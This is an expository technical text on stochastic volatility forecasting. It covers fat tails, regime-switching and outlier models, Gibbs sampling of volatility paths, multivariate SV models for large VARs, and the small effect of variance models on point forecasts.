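For fixed parameters, a GARCH model with normal shocks has a normal distribution one step ahead. An SV model has a mixture of normals with different variances, and therefore fat tails. The usual measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the error divided by the square of its variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If h is normal with mean m and variance V, then

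- E[ε²] = E[exp(h)] = exp(m + V/2)
- E[ε⁴] = 3E[exp(2h)] = 3 exp(2m + 2V)

The 3 in the second line is the fourth moment of a standard normal shock. Dividing the second line by the square of the first gives

kurtosis = 3 exp(2m + 2V)/exp(2m + V) = 3 exp(V)

*Hedging of time discrete auto-regressive stochastic volatility options* (2011) gives this formula for the long-run distribution. The formula applies at any horizon if V is the forecaster's uncertainty about log-volatility at that horizon. It is a special case of the general formula in *GARCH options via local risk minimization*, kurtosis = 3 + 3 Var(σ²)/(E[σ²])², which holds for normal shocks with any changing variance. GARCH errors therefore also have fat tails, both in the long run and at horizons of two or more steps. In the worked GARCH example, the long-run kurtosis is about 3.8.

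With ψ = 0.95 and τ = 0.2, V is 0.41 and the long-run kurtosis is 4.5. Replacing the mixture with a normal distribution of the same variance barely changes the 90% interval, whose half-width rises from the correct 1.79 to 1.82. The 99% interval becomes too narrow, with a half-width of 2.85 instead of 3.29. A forecaster who checks only the 90% interval will therefore see almost nothing wrong, even though the normal distribution underestimates the probability of extreme outcomes.

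### Rare shifts and recurring regimes

GARCH and SV models change the variance in every period. Abel and colleagues also tried a random variance shift model, based on a 1993 proposal by McCulloch and Tsay, in which the variance usually stays put:

- with probability 1 − p, σ_t = σ_{t−1}
- with probability p, σ_t = exp(β_t) σ_{t−1}, where β_t is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation κ

Intervals made during a calm spell rest mainly on the variance of that spell and much less on the average over the whole sample. The expected variance is

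E[σ²_{T+k}] = σ_T² [1 + p(exp(2κ²) − 1)]^k

With p = 0.02 and κ = 0.5, the variance has an 85% chance of staying constant over the next eight periods, and the expected variance rises by only 11%. But like the random walk, the model has no long-run level, so its expected variance grows without limit.

In a Markov-switching model, the variance moves between a fixed set of values, one for each regime, and can return to a value it has left. A transition matrix P contains the probabilities of moving from one regime to another or staying in the same one. If π_T is the row of current regime probabilities, the probabilities k steps ahead are π_T P^k, and the expected variance is the average of the regime variances weighted by these probabilities. *Bayes Inference via Gibbs Sampling of Autoregressive Time Series* (Albert and Chib, 1993) is an early Bayesian treatment that simulates the unobserved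 regimes as missing data.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the standard deviation is 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones, and that each regime has a 95% chance of continuing. The expected variance is then

E[σ²_{T+k}] = 5 ± 4 × 0.9^k

with a plus sign if the current period is turbulent and a minus sign if it is calm. From a calm period, the 90% half-width is 1.77 one step ahead and approaches 3.85 at long horizons. It never goes higher, because the variance cannot exceed that of the most turbulent regime. This makes long-range intervals more stable than those of a random-walk SV model, but a shock larger than anything in the sample has nowhere to go.

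More regimes make the model more flexible. *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (Shang and Woźniak, 2026) gives each shock in a vector autoregression its own regimes. It also allows more regimes than expected to be necessary, some of which can stay empty. The variances can change as often as those of an SV model, and the model is much faster to estimate. It also forecast better than SV in a system of ten US macroeconomic and financial variables. However, the individual regimes no longer have a clear meaning such as "calm" or "crisis".

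### Fat-tailed errors and outlier terms

Some large errors are isolated events, like a strike or a mistake in the data, with no bearing on the next period. Jacquier and colleagues allowed for them by multiplying the error by a second random scale:

ε_t = σ_t √λ_t z_t, where ν/λ_t follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom

The product √λ_t z_t, where z_t is standard normal, has a Student t distribution, with fatter tails when ν is smaller. The λ_t are independent of one another, so each affects only one period, while σ_t still follows an SV model. For ν above 2, the expected variance at every horizon is the SV formula multiplied by ν/(ν − 2), which is 1.25 when ν is 10.

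An outlier term serves the same purpose by treating unusually large errors as a separate category of rare events. The scale is normally 1, but with a small probability it takes a larger value for one period. If one error in a hundred is drawn with five times the usual scale, the expected variance is 24% higher in every future period. The 90% half-width rises only from 1.64 to 1.68, because most of the added variance is in the tails. Economists turned to such terms when the pandemic produced extreme observations in 2020.

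### Variance that depends on covariates, level or group

The variance can also depend on variables that the forecaster observes. The simplest form is a regression for the logarithm of the variance:

log σ²_{t+1} = γ₀ + γ₁x_t

Ferreira and colleagues combine this idea with stochastic volatility. In their model, log-volatility depends on its own past and on past output growth, inflation and the spread between corporate and government bond yields. A jump in the spread can therefore widen next quarter's interval for output before there has been a large error in forecasting output. Forecasting more than one step ahead requires forecasts of the covariates too, and uncertainty about them makes the tails fatter. They compare their model with a version that drops these links, but that version also drops the effect of volatility on the economic variables, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the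 covariates add to the variance.

The sign of the last error can matter as well as its size. Stock markets tend to become more volatile after falls than after rises, a pattern called the leverage effect. Jacquier and colleagues model it as a correlation between e_t and the shock to log-volatility. With a correlation of −0.6, the expected variance is 60% higher after a fall of 1.5 standard deviations than after an equal rise. When they simulated such a model, values more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean occurred 1.85% of the time, and values equally far above it occurred 0.85% of the time. A forecast interval that extends equally far above and below the mean would not account for this difference.

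Many series have larger errors when their level is higher. If the typical error is a fixed percentage of the level, modelling the logarithm of the series makes the error variance constant, so a volatility model isn't needed.

In population data the variance often depends on age. If deaths in an age group are independent events, a group with an expected 100 deaths a year has random variation of about 10% in its death rate, and a group with 10,000 has about 1%. A single variance for the logarithms of all the death rates would give intervals that are too narrow for the small group and too wide for the large one. One remedy is to give each group a its own baseline, μ_a, and let all groups share the movements over time:

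log σ²_{a,t} = μ_a + h_t

If h_t is constant, the intervals differ between ages but do not respond to turbulent years.

### Rolling windows and discounting

A forecaster can avoid these equations by estimating the variance from recent errors only. A rolling window averages the last n squared errors with equal weights. If n is 40 and the average is 1, an error of 3 that replaces an error of 1 raises the estimate to 1.2. The large error stays in the average for forty periods and then drops out, which narrows the forecast interval even if errors have not recently become smaller.

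Discounting avoids the sudden drop by letting the weights decline gradually:

s_{t+1} = δs_t + (1 − δ)ε_t²

where s_t is the variance estimate and δ is slightly below 1. This is a GARCH equation with ω = 0 and coefficients that sum to 1, so the expected variance is the same at every horizon. With δ = 0.9, an error of 3 raises the variance from 1 to 1.8, exactly as in the GARCH example, but the forecaster expects it to remain at 1.8 indefinitely.

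A stochastic volatility (SV) model can also estimate the variance by discounting past squared errors. Shephard describes a random-walk model that does this and has exact formulas for its one-step forecasts, so it avoids the heavy computation that other SV models need. The formulas depend on a "highly contrived" distribution for the volatility shocks, and they seem to fail if log-volatility has a long-run level. Shephard suspected that the approach might be a dead end for that reason, but the limitation may not matter to a forecaster who only wants a quick estimate of the current variance.

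### The same large error under different models

Suppose a long calm spell with a standard deviation of 1 ends with an error of 3. How much the next period's variance rises depends on which explanations for the error the model allows. In the SV rows below, log-volatility follows a random walk, and the forecaster's distribution for it before the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.2. Those rows give the rise at the most probable value of log-volatility after the error.

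| Model | Rise in the next variance | Expected path after that |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window, 40 periods | 20% | Flat |
| Discounting, δ = 0.9 | 80% | Flat |
| GARCH, as above | 80% | Excess shrinks by 5% a step |
| SV, normal errors | about 60% | Median flat, mean rises slowly |
| SV, Student t errors (ν = 5) | about 30% | Median flat, mean rises slowly |
| Markov switching, as above | about 250% | Close to the long-run average |

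The Markov-switching model reacts most because an error of 3 is eighteen times as probable in the turbulent regime as in the calm one, which raises the probability of turbulence from 5% to 49%. The reaction can also reverse quickly. An error of 0.5 in the next period would cut the probability to 26%. A model with rare permanent shifts starts from a lower probability of change, so a run of large errors is usually needed to move the interval much. Once the evidence is strong, the interval moves to a new width and stays there.

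Jacquier and colleagues fitted stochastic volatility models with normal and with Student t errors to the pound-dollar exchange rate up to 23 September 1985, then forecast volatility from there. The rate moved sharply that day, the first trading day after five governments agreed to push the dollar down. The normal model could account for the move only through higher volatility, so its forecasts were much higher afterwards. The Student t model attributed part of the move to a one-day outlier.

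The following weeks were calm. With those weeks included, the Student t model attributed most of the move to the outlier, and its estimate of volatility on 23 September fell. A forecaster on the day could not have known this. Charts of estimated volatility usually use the whole sample, including later data, so they make turning points look clearer than they were at the time. Forecast intervals have to rely on the less certain estimate available at the time. After a single large error, their width depends heavily on the probabilities the model assigned beforehand to outliers, turbulent spells and lasting shifts.

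## How are stochastic volatility models fitted, for one series and for many?

To set the width of the next interval, a forecaster has to estimate the current volatility and how fast volatility can move. In a GARCH model this is fairly easy. The parameters and past errors determine every variance, so the likelihood is a product of one-period densities that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. In an SV model the variance also has shocks of its own, so the likelihood has to average over every path that log-volatility might have taken:

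p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | h, θ) p(h | θ) dh

Here h is the path h_1, …, h_T, and θ denotes the parameters. The integral has one dimension per period, so fifty years of quarterly data make it 200-dimensional. The path's log density, log p(h | θ), is quadratic in h, but each error adds the term −h_t/2 − ½ε_t² exp(−h_t) to the log of the integrand. Because of the exponential, the integral has no closed form. For the quarterly data, a numerical grid with ten points per period would need 10²⁰⁰ evaluations.

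Bayesian forecasters usually avoid the integral by treating the log-volatilities as extra unknowns and drawing them from the posterior distribution along with the parameters.

### A Gibbs sampler for one series

A Gibbs sampler draws one group of unknowns at a time, given the latest values of all the others. As Martin and colleagues explain, these conditional distributions are often simple even when the joint distribution is not, and under certain conditions the draws converge to the joint posterior. For an autoregression with stochastic volatility, each round has four steps:

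1. **Draw the coefficients, given the volatilities.** Dividing each period's equation by σ_t gives every error a variance of 1, which leaves an ordinary regression. With a normal prior, the coefficients have a normal posterior. A quarter with a standard deviation of 3 gets one-ninth of the weight of a quarter with a standard deviation of 1.
2. **Take logs of the squared residuals.** Since ε_t = exp(h_t/2)e_t, this gives log ε_t² = h_t + log e_t², which is log-volatility plus noise.
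3. **Draw the log-volatility path**, given these values and the current μ, ψ and τ.
4. **Draw μ, ψ and τ, given the path.** This is a regression of h_t on h_{t−1}.

The sampler repeats the round thousands of times, and the forecaster discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting values.

For step 4, Chan (2021), in *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs*, gives the distributions. If the prior for τ² is inverse-gamma with shape ν and scale S, the new draw comes from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape ν + T/2 and scale

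S + ½[(1 − ψ²)(h_1 − μ)² + Σ(h_t − μ − ψ(h_{t−1} − μ))²]

where the sum runs over the squared shocks to log-volatility from period 2 onwards. The draw for ψ needs a small correction, because ψ also affects the distribution of h_1. Chan proposes a value from a normal distribution restricted to the range from −1 to 1, then accepts or rejects it with a probability that makes up the difference. An accept-or-reject rule of this kind is called a Metropolis step.

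Step 3 is the hardest because the noise term, log e_t², is far from normal. It has a mean of −1.27, a variance of 4.93 and a long left tail. When σ_t is 1, an error of 3 gives a log square of 2.2, about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, while an error of 0.01 gives −9.2, about 3.6 standard deviations below it. A sampler that assumed normal noise would treat the tiny error as strong evidence of low volatility, even though an error close to zero can occur by chance in a volatile quarter.

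### Drawing the volatility path

In 1994 Jacquier, Polson and Rossi solved the problem by drawing one log-volatility at a time, using the original errors without taking logs. Given its two neighbours, h_t has a normal distribution with variance τ²/(1 + ψ²). The sampler combines this distribution with the density of that period's error. The result isn't a standard distribution, so the sampler draws a candidate from a similar one and uses a Metropolis step to accept or reject it.

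The method is valid but slow. With ψ = 0.95 and τ = 0.2, each h_t has a standard deviation of 0.14 given its neighbours, while log-volatility overall has a standard deviation of 0.64. Twenty consecutive quarters can therefore move up together only in many small steps, and successive draws of the path are nearly identical.

Four years later Kim, Shephard and Chib found a way to draw the whole path at once. They approximated the distribution of log e_t² by a mixture of seven normal distributions. The sampler first draws an indicator for each period of which normal distribution the noise came from. Given the indicators, log ε_t² is h_t plus normal noise with a known mean and variance. The sampler can then run the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden series through normal noise, forward through the data and draw the complete path in a backward pass.

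Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, stresses Del Negro and Primiceri's point that the sampler should draw the log-volatilities immediately after the indicators. The coefficient step does not use the indicators, so the old ones are out of date once the coefficients change. If the same steps run in another order, the sampler can converge to the wrong distribution.

Even when the sampler draws the whole path at once, τ can move slowly. In step 4 the sampler draws τ² given a path of, say, 200 values, which fix it to within about 10%. The next path then reflects the new τ, so τ changes only a little in each round, even if the data are compatible with values from 0.1 to 0.3. An alternative version of the model writes h_t = μ + τg_t, where g_t is a path whose shocks have variance 1. Now τ is a regression coefficient that can change a lot while g_t stays the same. This version works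 well when τ is small and badly when it is large. In 2014 Kastner and Frühwirth-Schnatter proposed interweaving the two versions. In each round the sampler draws the parameters under one version, converts the path, and draws them again under the other. This adds little computing time, because the slow step, drawing the path, happens only once per round.

The mixture method only works for models that become linear after taking logs. For other models, Chan's review describes two options that are more general but need more computation. One is a Metropolis step that updates the whole volatility path at once. Random candidates tend to give highly autocorrelated draws, so the better versions first find the most probable path, then draw candidates from a normal distribution around it.

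The other option is a particle filter. It simulates several thousand possible values of h_1, called particles, and weights each by the density it gives to the first error. It then resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, moves each one forward with a random shock, and repeats this for the next period. The product of the average weights from each period is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. As Martin and colleagues explain, a Metropolis sampler that uses this estimate instead of the true likelihood still converges to the exact posterior. But each trial value of the parameters requires a new pass through the data. The simplest particle filter also performs poorly in many applications, because it moves the particles without using the next observation. If a calm spell ends with an error of five standard deviations, only a handful of particles will have a volatility high enough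 to explain it.

The inefficiency factor measures how well a sampler has worked. It is roughly the number of successive draws that carry as much information as one independent draw. Hiraki and colleagues estimated a model of 20 US series with an extended version of the mixture method, running it for 170,000 rounds after a burn-in of 30,000 and keeping every fifth draw. The inefficiency factors for τ ranged from 9 to 214. If these factors refer to the 34,000 draws they kept, the worst case (capacity utilisation in manufacturing) is equivalent to about 160 independent draws, which is enough to estimate a posterior mean but not the tails.

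### From posterior draws to an interval

Each retained draw contains a full set of parameters and a value for the latest log-volatility, h_T. For an interval k periods ahead, the forecaster takes each draw in turn and does the following:

1. Simulate future log-volatility one period at a time, from h_{T+1} to h_{T+k}, using the draw's own h_T, μ, ψ and τ.
2. Draw a standard normal shock for each future period and multiply it by exp(h/2) for that period to get the forecast error.
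3. Feed the errors through the forecasting equation in order, so that the simulated y_{T+1} helps to determine y_{T+2}, and so on up to y_{T+k}.

Percentiles of the simulated values give the interval at each horizon. With 10,000 independent draws, 500 values lie beyond each end of a 90% interval but only 50 lie beyond each end of a 99% interval, so the 99% limits are less precise.

Exact formulas can replace some of these simulation steps. Hiraki and colleagues simulate only the future log-volatilities. Given each simulated path, their model is linear with normal errors, so they calculate the forecast's mean and variance directly, then average over the paths. They chose this approach because simulating the future values of their model's common factors can be numerically unstable.

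Skipping step 1 and holding the variance at its latest estimate makes the interval too narrow, because it ignores both the uncertainty about h_T and future volatility shocks. Suppose log-volatility follows a random walk with τ = 0.2, the forecaster's uncertainty about h_T has a variance of 0.16, and the latest variance estimate is 1. The fixed-variance 90% interval for the error is then ±1.645, which contains 88.7% of errors one period ahead and 87.1% eight periods ahead. The fixed-variance 99% interval contains 98.0% and 96.7%, so eight periods ahead, errors fall outside it more than three times as often as the forecast implies.

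A frozen variance also ignores any return to the long-run level. This matters most after a crisis, when it makes forecast intervals too wide. In a stationary model with ψ = 0.95, if the standard deviation is now three times its usual value, its median twenty periods later will be only about 1.5 times the usual value. The frozen interval would still be three times as wide as usual.

### The prior on the volatility of volatility

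Long-range intervals depend heavily on τ, but the data contain little information about it. A single error locates log-volatility about as well as a direct measurement whose noise has a variance of 2, because the second derivative of the log density of ε_t with respect to h_t averages −½. When τ is 0.2, the change in log-volatility from one quarter to the next has a variance of 0.04, fifty times smaller. Individual changes of that size are too small to detect, so the sampler has to infer τ from slow drifts over many quarters, and a short sample contains few of these.

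Even a long sample may leave τ uncertain. Hiraki and colleagues used 259 quarters of data, from 1960 to 2024. For the series-specific volatility of finished-goods producer prices, the posterior mean of τ was 0.17, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.56. For payroll employment, where volatility varied much more, the interval was 0.80 to 1.57.

The table shows how such uncertainty affects forecasts. It gives the half-width of the 90% interval for the error in a single future quarter, assuming random-walk log-volatility and a current variance known to be 1.

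| τ | 8 quarters ahead | 40 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

If 0.1 and 0.4 fit the sample about equally well, the prior largely determines the width of the ten-year interval, but it has much less effect on the two-year interval.

The usual prior is inverse-gamma, which makes step 4 of the sampler simple. In that step's formula, the shape parameter ν has the same effect as 2ν extra observed shocks to log-volatility, so a prior with ν = 5 counts as 10 shocks, compared with 100 from 100 quarters of data. The prior can carry much more weight than this comparison suggests, because the real shocks are hidden and can be estimated only poorly from the data.

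An inverse-gamma prior also makes constant variance impossible, because its density falls to zero as τ approaches zero. Hiraki and colleagues set its shape and scale parameters to 0.005 to keep the prior weak. The density for τ² is then highest near 0.005, where τ is about 0.07. At 0.0005, where τ is about 0.02, it is 800 times lower. Even this weak prior therefore pushes the estimate of τ upwards for a series whose variance hardly moves. Kastner and Frühwirth-Schnatter gave τ a normal prior centred on zero, ignoring its sign, which lets the posterior concentrate near zero when the data support a constant variance. A forecaster can test how much the prior matters by refitting the model with a different one and comparing the intervals.

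### One volatility for each series: the triangular model

In a VAR, the errors of different series are correlated, so the forecaster needs a model for the whole covariance matrix Σ_t. With 20 series, it has 210 distinct elements. These can't vary freely, because every weighted sum of the errors, including the difference between any two, must have a positive variance.

Cogley and Sargent met this requirement in 2005 by building the errors from uncorrelated shocks in a fixed order. With two series:

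ε_1t = u_1t
ε_2t = b u_1t + u_2t

Each shock u_it has its own log-volatility h_it. The variance of the first error is exp(h_1t), and the variance of the second is b² exp(h_1t) + exp(h_2t). With more series, each error combines its own shock with the shocks of the series before it, so the weights form a triangular matrix. In the basic version, the log-volatilities move independently, and variances rise together only because the series share shocks. Primiceri, also in 2005, let the weights, such as b, change over time too. Chan's review describes Primiceri's model as perhaps the most widely used in empirical macroeconomics, at least for small systems.

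The weakness of the triangular model is that it depends on the order of the series. In the example, a jump in h_1t widens the intervals for both series, but a jump in h_2t widens only the second. Reversing the order reverses this pattern and changes the prior that the model implies for Σ_t. Chan cites a test by Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin, who forecast four macroeconomic variables with Primiceri's model in every possible order. The point forecasts were essentially the same, but the density forecasts could differ substantially. Four variables have 24 orders, and twenty have over two quintillion, so a forecaster with a large model can't try them all.

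Computing time used to limit these models to a few series. The number of VAR coefficients grows with the square of the number of series, n, and the time needed to draw them jointly grows with the cube of the number of coefficients, so the total time grows with n⁶. Drawing the coefficients one equation at a time reduces this to n⁴, so doubling the number of series multiplies the work by 16 instead of 64. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino published this method in 2019, but it was only an approximation because it left out some terms that link the equations. In 2022, they and Chan published a corrected version whose computing time also grows with n⁴.

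Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, use the corrected method. They warn that a faster alternative, which places the priors on the coefficients after separating the shocks, is a different model whose posterior can differ substantially. They also cite early evidence that it forecasts less well.

### One volatility for all: the common model

Common stochastic volatility is much simpler. A single log-volatility scales the whole matrix:

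Σ_t = exp(h_t) Σ

In the common volatility model, all the error variances rise and fall in the same proportion, and the correlations never change. If the variance of GDP errors doubles, so does the variance of inflation errors. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino proposed the model in 2016, after estimating separate volatilities for 14 US series and finding that one component explained about 66% of their variation. The model can't represent the remaining third. For example, a disturbance confined to energy prices would widen the intervals for every series or, if the other series outweighed it, hardly widen any.

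With this restriction, computing time grows only with n³ if the priors have a particular form, and a model with dozens of series takes minutes to estimate instead of hours. The model can also estimate the current volatility far more precisely. If Σ is known, the errors of n series in one quarter give an estimate of h_t with a noise variance of 2/n, which is 0.1 for 20 series and 2 for one. If the series really do share a common volatility, the intervals can respond to a crisis within a quarter or two.

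The order of the series makes no difference. However, the priors that make the model fast must shrink the coefficients on a variable's own past and on other variables' past equally, even though a variable's own past usually matters more in forecasting.

### A few shared volatilities: the factor model

Factor stochastic volatility lies between these extremes. It splits the errors into a part that comes from a few common factors, f_t, and a part specific to each series:

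ε_t = L f_t + u_t

The matrix L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. Every factor and every u_it has its own log-volatility, so a model with n series and r factors has n + r log-volatilities. When a factor becomes more volatile, the forecast intervals widen for all the series that load on it, and the correlations between those series strengthen. A disturbance in one series can still leave the others unaffected.

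The sampler also has to draw the factors. Given the factors, the VAR separates into n unrelated regressions, so estimation is reasonably quick even for large n, though slower than for the common model. The forecaster must choose the number of factors, either by comparing models or by starting with many and using a prior that shrinks the later ones towards zero.

Many studies force L to be triangular to define the factors uniquely, but this makes the results depend on the order of the series again. Chan, Eisenstat and Yu showed that this restriction is unnecessary when the volatilities change over time and r is at most (n − 1)/2. The data then determine the loadings except for the factors' signs and numbering, which don't affect forecasts.

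### Removing the dependence on order

Forecasters can also repair the triangular model itself. Chan, Koop and Yu replace the triangular matrix with a full one, so that every series can respond to every shock. Their model still has one log-volatility per shock, and the sampler can draw the coefficients one equation at a time. Wu and Koop instead let the eigenvalues of Σ_t change over time, and their method is also fast enough for large datasets.

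Other order-invariant models draw the entire covariance matrix from a Wishart process, a random process whose values are valid covariance matrices. Most versions are too slow for large systems. A version that discounts past data has fast exact formulas, but its point and density forecasts tended to be worse than those of standard SV models in the test by Arias and colleagues. It appears to have too few parameters for macroeconomic data.

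| Model | How volatilities move together | Log-volatilities | Cost of estimation | Depends on order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Through shared shocks, in a fixed order | n | Grows with n⁴ | Yes |
| Common | In exact proportion | 1 | Grows with n³, with restricted priors | No |
| Factor | Through a few common factors | n + r | Slower than common, feasible for large n | Only if L is triangular |
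| Full matrix | Through shared shocks, in any direction | n | Also one equation at a time | No |

### Chan's comparison for large VARs

Chan compared the triangular, common and factor models to find out which of these assumptions suits macroeconomic data. The data were 30 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2019, including GDP and its components, inflation, labour-market variables and interest rates. Chan fitted VARs with four lags to 7, 15 and all 30 series.

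The main measure was the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed data under a model, averaged over the model's prior. Its logarithm equals the sum of the model's one-step log scores from the first observation to the last, so it penalises models that are more complex than the data justify. Calculating it requires solving the integral at the start of this section for models with thousands of unknowns. Chan integrated out the VAR coefficients with exact formulas and the log-volatilities by simulation. In a test on artificial data with 10 series, the correct one of the three models had the highest marginal likelihood in all 300 datasets. When the true variance was constant, a constant-variance model had the highest marginal likelihood in almost all of 100 datasets.

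Chan also scored real forecasts from 1975 onwards, using the joint log score for all the series in the model. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Measure | Series | Common | Triangular | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | 7 | −2,410 | −2,315 | −2,318 |
| | 15 | −6,618 | −6,443 | −6,454 |
| | 30 | −12,024 | −11,382 | −11,567 |
| Log score, one quarter ahead | 7 | −1,719 | −1,625 | −1,613 |
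| | 15 | −4,764 | −4,612 | −4,604 |
| | 30 | −8,579 | −8,035 | −8,424 |
| Log score, four quarters ahead | 7 | −2,321 | −2,311 | −2,312 |
| | 15 | −5,631 | −5,821 | −5,772 |
| | 30 | −10,030 | −11,739 | −11,348 |

All three models did better than a constant-variance VAR on every measure. The triangular model had the highest marginal likelihood at every system size, and the factor model was close behind except in the largest system. Both forecast better than the common model one quarter ahead. With 30 series, the triangular model's lead over the common model was 544 points, or about 0.1 per series per quarter. The factor model may have been at a disadvantage with 30 series, because Chan used four factors in all the forecasts, while the marginal likelihood for that system was highest with ten.

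In the 15-series comparison, the triangular and factor models' whole advantage over the common model came from their priors on the coefficients, not from their separate volatilities. Their priors could shrink the coefficients on other variables more strongly than those on a variable's own past, and the common model's could not. In the factor model, the estimated prior variance was almost a hundred times as large for own lags as for other variables' lags. When Chan refitted the models with equal shrinkage for both, the triangular model's log marginal likelihood fell from −6,443 to −6,620 and the factor model's from −6,454 to −6,658, both below the common model's −6,618.

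Four quarters ahead, the common model scored best of the three with both 15 and 30 series, and with 30 it led by more than 1,300 points. Chan doesn't explain this reversal. One possible reason is that errors in many separately estimated volatilities accumulate with the horizon, while a single volatility is easier to estimate. The test with equal priors can't settle the question because the marginal likelihood measures only one-step forecasts. Joint log scores combine all the series and their correlations, so a better score doesn't guarantee better coverage for any one series.

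The deviance information criterion, another measure that balances fit against complexity, ranked the common model first for the seven-series system, whereas the marginal likelihood ranked it last. Adding an outlier term to the triangular model further improved its marginal likelihood at all three sizes, even though the data end before the pandemic.

### When volatility also moves the centre

In all the models so far, volatility affects only the covariance matrix of the errors. Hiraki and colleagues (2026) combined a factor model with a volatility-in-mean term, which lets volatility shift the forecast itself. In simplified form, the equation for series i is

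y_it = (past values of all series) + L_i f_t + β_i exp(h_it/2) + exp(h_it/2)e_it

where L_i contains the loadings of series i. The coefficient β_i measures how much the centre moves when the standard deviation of the series' own error changes. The factors in the main version have some persistence of their own, so they help to predict later values as well. In an extended version, shocks to the factors can also be correlated with shocks to their volatility, as in the leverage effect for shares.

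The 20 US series gave three recognisable factors: real activity, prices and financial conditions. β_i was clearly negative for several measures of real activity, including GDP growth (−0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to −0.03) and capacity utilisation (−1.37). A larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a larger effect, because the effect also depends on how volatile the series' own error normally is. At the estimated average log-volatility, doubling the standard deviation of that error lowers the centre of the forecast by 0.08 standard deviations of the series for GDP growth and by 0.02 for capacity utilisation. These shifts are tiny in an ordinary quarter, but in a crisis they grow in proportion to the error's standard deviation.

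Hiraki and colleagues compared their model's forecasts from 2000 onwards with those of a VAR that has a separate volatility for each series. The table shows how much the extended version of their model reduced squared error one quarter ahead. Negative numbers mean it did worse than the VAR.

| Series | Normal periods | Financial crisis, 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 6% | −14% |
| Federal funds rate | −36% | 52% |
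| Five-year Treasury yield minus federal funds rate | 17% | 75% |

The crisis figures come from only eight quarters, and they vary with the forecast horizon. Four quarters ahead, the model's squared error for the federal funds rate in the crisis was almost twice the benchmark's. The comparison also mixes the effects of the factors with those of the volatility-in-mean term. To isolate the term's effect, Hiraki and colleagues added it to an otherwise identical factor model. One quarter ahead, adding the term reduced the squared error for GDP growth by 2% in normal periods and 10% in the crisis. For the gap between Aaa corporate bond yields and the federal funds rate, it increased the error by 5% in normal periods and 18% in the crisis.

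Most of the factor models fell behind the benchmark on the log score when the crisis began, then overtook it within a few quarters for most of the eight series that Hiraki and colleagues examined closely. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the log scores in the crisis differed little between factors with and without persistence.

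## Why does a better variance model often leave point forecasts almost unchanged?

In most stochastic volatility models, the error variance determines the spread of the forecast but not its centre. A better variance estimate can therefore change the interval a lot while hardly changing the point forecast. The volatility-in-mean model of Hiraki and colleagues is an exception because its variance also affects the centre.

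### The best point forecast under squared error

Let y = m + σe, where e has mean zero and variance one, and let x be any point forecast of y. Its expected squared error is

E[(y − x)²] = (m − x)² + σ²

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when x = m, whatever σ is. A larger σ raises every forecaster's RMSE but doesn't change which forecast is best.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the mean of the predictive distribution minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. If the errors are symmetric, the mean and the median are both m, so a better variance model does not lower the mean absolute error (MAE) either.

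The argument also holds several periods ahead if the model is linear. In the autoregression y_t = φy_{t−1} + σ_t e_t, the best forecast k periods ahead is φ^k y_T, which does not contain the variance.

### How the variance reaches the coefficients

The variance affects point forecasts indirectly because the forecaster has to estimate m. Ordinary least squares weights all past observations equally, whereas weighted least squares weights each one by 1/σ_t², as the coefficient step of the Gibbs sampler for stochastic volatility does.

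Romano and Wolf (2017), in *Resurrecting weighted least squares*, explain that for independent observations, ordinary least squares remains unbiased when the variance changes and loses only precision. Ordinary and weighted least squares estimate the same coefficients, so their forecasts differ only through estimation error, which is usually a small part of the total forecast error.

Take the series whose standard deviation is 1 in half the periods and 3 in the other half, and suppose the forecaster estimates its mean from 100 observations. The variance of the unweighted average is

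(50 × 1 + 50 × 9)/100² = 0.05

With the correct weights it is

1/(50/1 + 50/9) = 0.018

Weighting therefore cuts the estimation variance by almost two-thirds, from 0.05 to 0.018. But the next observation's own error has an average variance of 5 over the two kinds of period, so the RMSE falls only 0.3%, from √5.05 = 2.247 without weights to √5.018 = 2.240 with them. As calculated earlier, intervals that assume constant variance score 28% worse than intervals that use the correct variances.

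The difference in RMSE is larger in calm periods, at 1.6%, because there is less noise to obscure it. It shrinks as data accumulate, falling below 0.1% overall with 400 observations. The difference in the interval score remains, because more data cannot make a constant variance fit both calm and volatile periods.

A forecaster who cares about the coefficient itself may benefit greatly from weighting. In the example, it cuts the standard error of the mean from 0.22 to 0.13, enough to change the result of many significance tests. *Weighted Least Squares Estimates of Return Predictability Regressions* reports similarly large efficiency gains for stock returns, and its conclusions about which variables predict returns differ substantially from those of ordinary least squares. Such a result can matter a great deal for financial theory even if the RMSE barely changes.

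### Autoregressions gain less from weighting

In an autoregression the predictor is the series' own past, which also swings more widely in turbulent periods. A turbulent observation has a noisier outcome but a more informative predictor. Patilea and Raïssi (2010), in *Adaptive estimation of vector autoregressive models with time-varying variance*, derive the large-sample variances of the coefficients under both methods, for a variance that follows a fixed path over time. For a single series, the ratio of the unweighted variance to the weighted one is

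(average of σ⁴)/(average of σ²)²

In the example this ratio is 41/25 = 1.64, compared with 0.05/0.018 = 2.78 for the mean. If the variance changes slowly, estimating the coefficient with one lag and 100 observations adds about 1.64% to the mean squared error without weights and 1% with them, so the RMSE again differs by about 0.3%.

In a VAR, the gain varies from one coefficient to another. Suppose a series with constant error variance helps predict another series whose error variance alternates between 1 and 9, and the two series' errors are uncorrelated. Patilea and Raïssi's formulas then give a ratio of 2.78 for the coefficient that links them, the same as for a mean. If both variances rise and fall together, the ratio falls back to 1.64.

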